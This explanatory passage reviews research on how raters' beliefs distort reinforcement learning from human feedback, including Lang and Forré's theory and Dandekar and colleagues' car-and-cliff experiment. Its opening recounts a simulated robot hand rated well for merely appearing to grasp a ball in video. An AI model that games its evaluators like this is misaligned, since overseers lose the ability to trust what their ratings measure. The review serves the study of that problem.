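In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes gave the hand good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball in the video. Suppose a rater cares about grasping the ball and about not knocking the table. They give 5 to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball cleanly, and 2 to one in which they believe it also knocked the table. Grasping is therefore worth 5 and knocking the table −3. If the hand never touched anything in the first video, a program with access to the rater's beliefs can still infer that grasping is worth 5, while assigning the attempt a value of 0.

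This recovers the rater's values if their beliefs vary enough between videos to separate every combination of features that could really occur. If the rater thought that the hand knocked the table every time it grasped the ball, the ratings would reveal only the combined value of the grasp and the knock, which is 2. A program trained on those ratings could not learn how much better a grasp without the knock would be.

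Nobody has a complete list of the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré also ask when a substitute is good enough. It is if a linear formula translates it into the rater's own features consistently with the rater's beliefs, and if the ratings can separate the values that matter. They suggest looking for such features inside large AI models, which may represent many of the things people care about. A longer list is more likely to include what the rater has in mind, but it gives the program more values to separate. The proposal is theoretical, and most of the analysis assumes that raters can give an exact number for how good an attempt seems.

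### Raters who doubt the driver

Ratings may also depend on what people think a system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who trusts the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road and one who doesn't will prefer the long one, even if both want to arrive quickly without going over the cliff.

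To test whether such beliefs affect real ratings, they recruited 259 people online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive safely and overtake a slower one, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. Each pair contrasted faster driving that could go badly wrong if the car repeated it imperfectly with slower, more cautious driving.

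After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. They used only the answers that people were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

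People's written comments showed that the crash video clearly lowered their opinion of the car. But watching a crash might make anyone favour caution for a while, whatever they think of the car. Showing a crash caused by a different driver would have helped to separate these two effects. The researchers also excluded more than 40 per cent of the people they recruited, so the result needs repeating.

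Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge an action by how well the system will be able to follow it up after training, rather than by how well a perfect system would. They tested this with simulated raters and an agent that made a fixed share of its moves at random near a cliff. When half the moves were random, the average score was −7.4 with raters who knew this and −8.5 with raters who assumed perfect control. When no moves were random, the score was 7.9 with raters who knew this and 3.5 with raters who thought half were random. Accurate beliefs gave the best score at three of the four levels of randomness tested. The exception was when one move in ten was random, where the score was 1.5 with accurate beliefs and 3.1 with raters who assumed perfect control.

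They recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of rating. This would make the ratings more suitable for training that system, but it would not separate the raters' doubts about the system from their preferences. A program that ignores those doubts may infer that people like long, slow routes, and keep the car on them even after it can take the short road safely.
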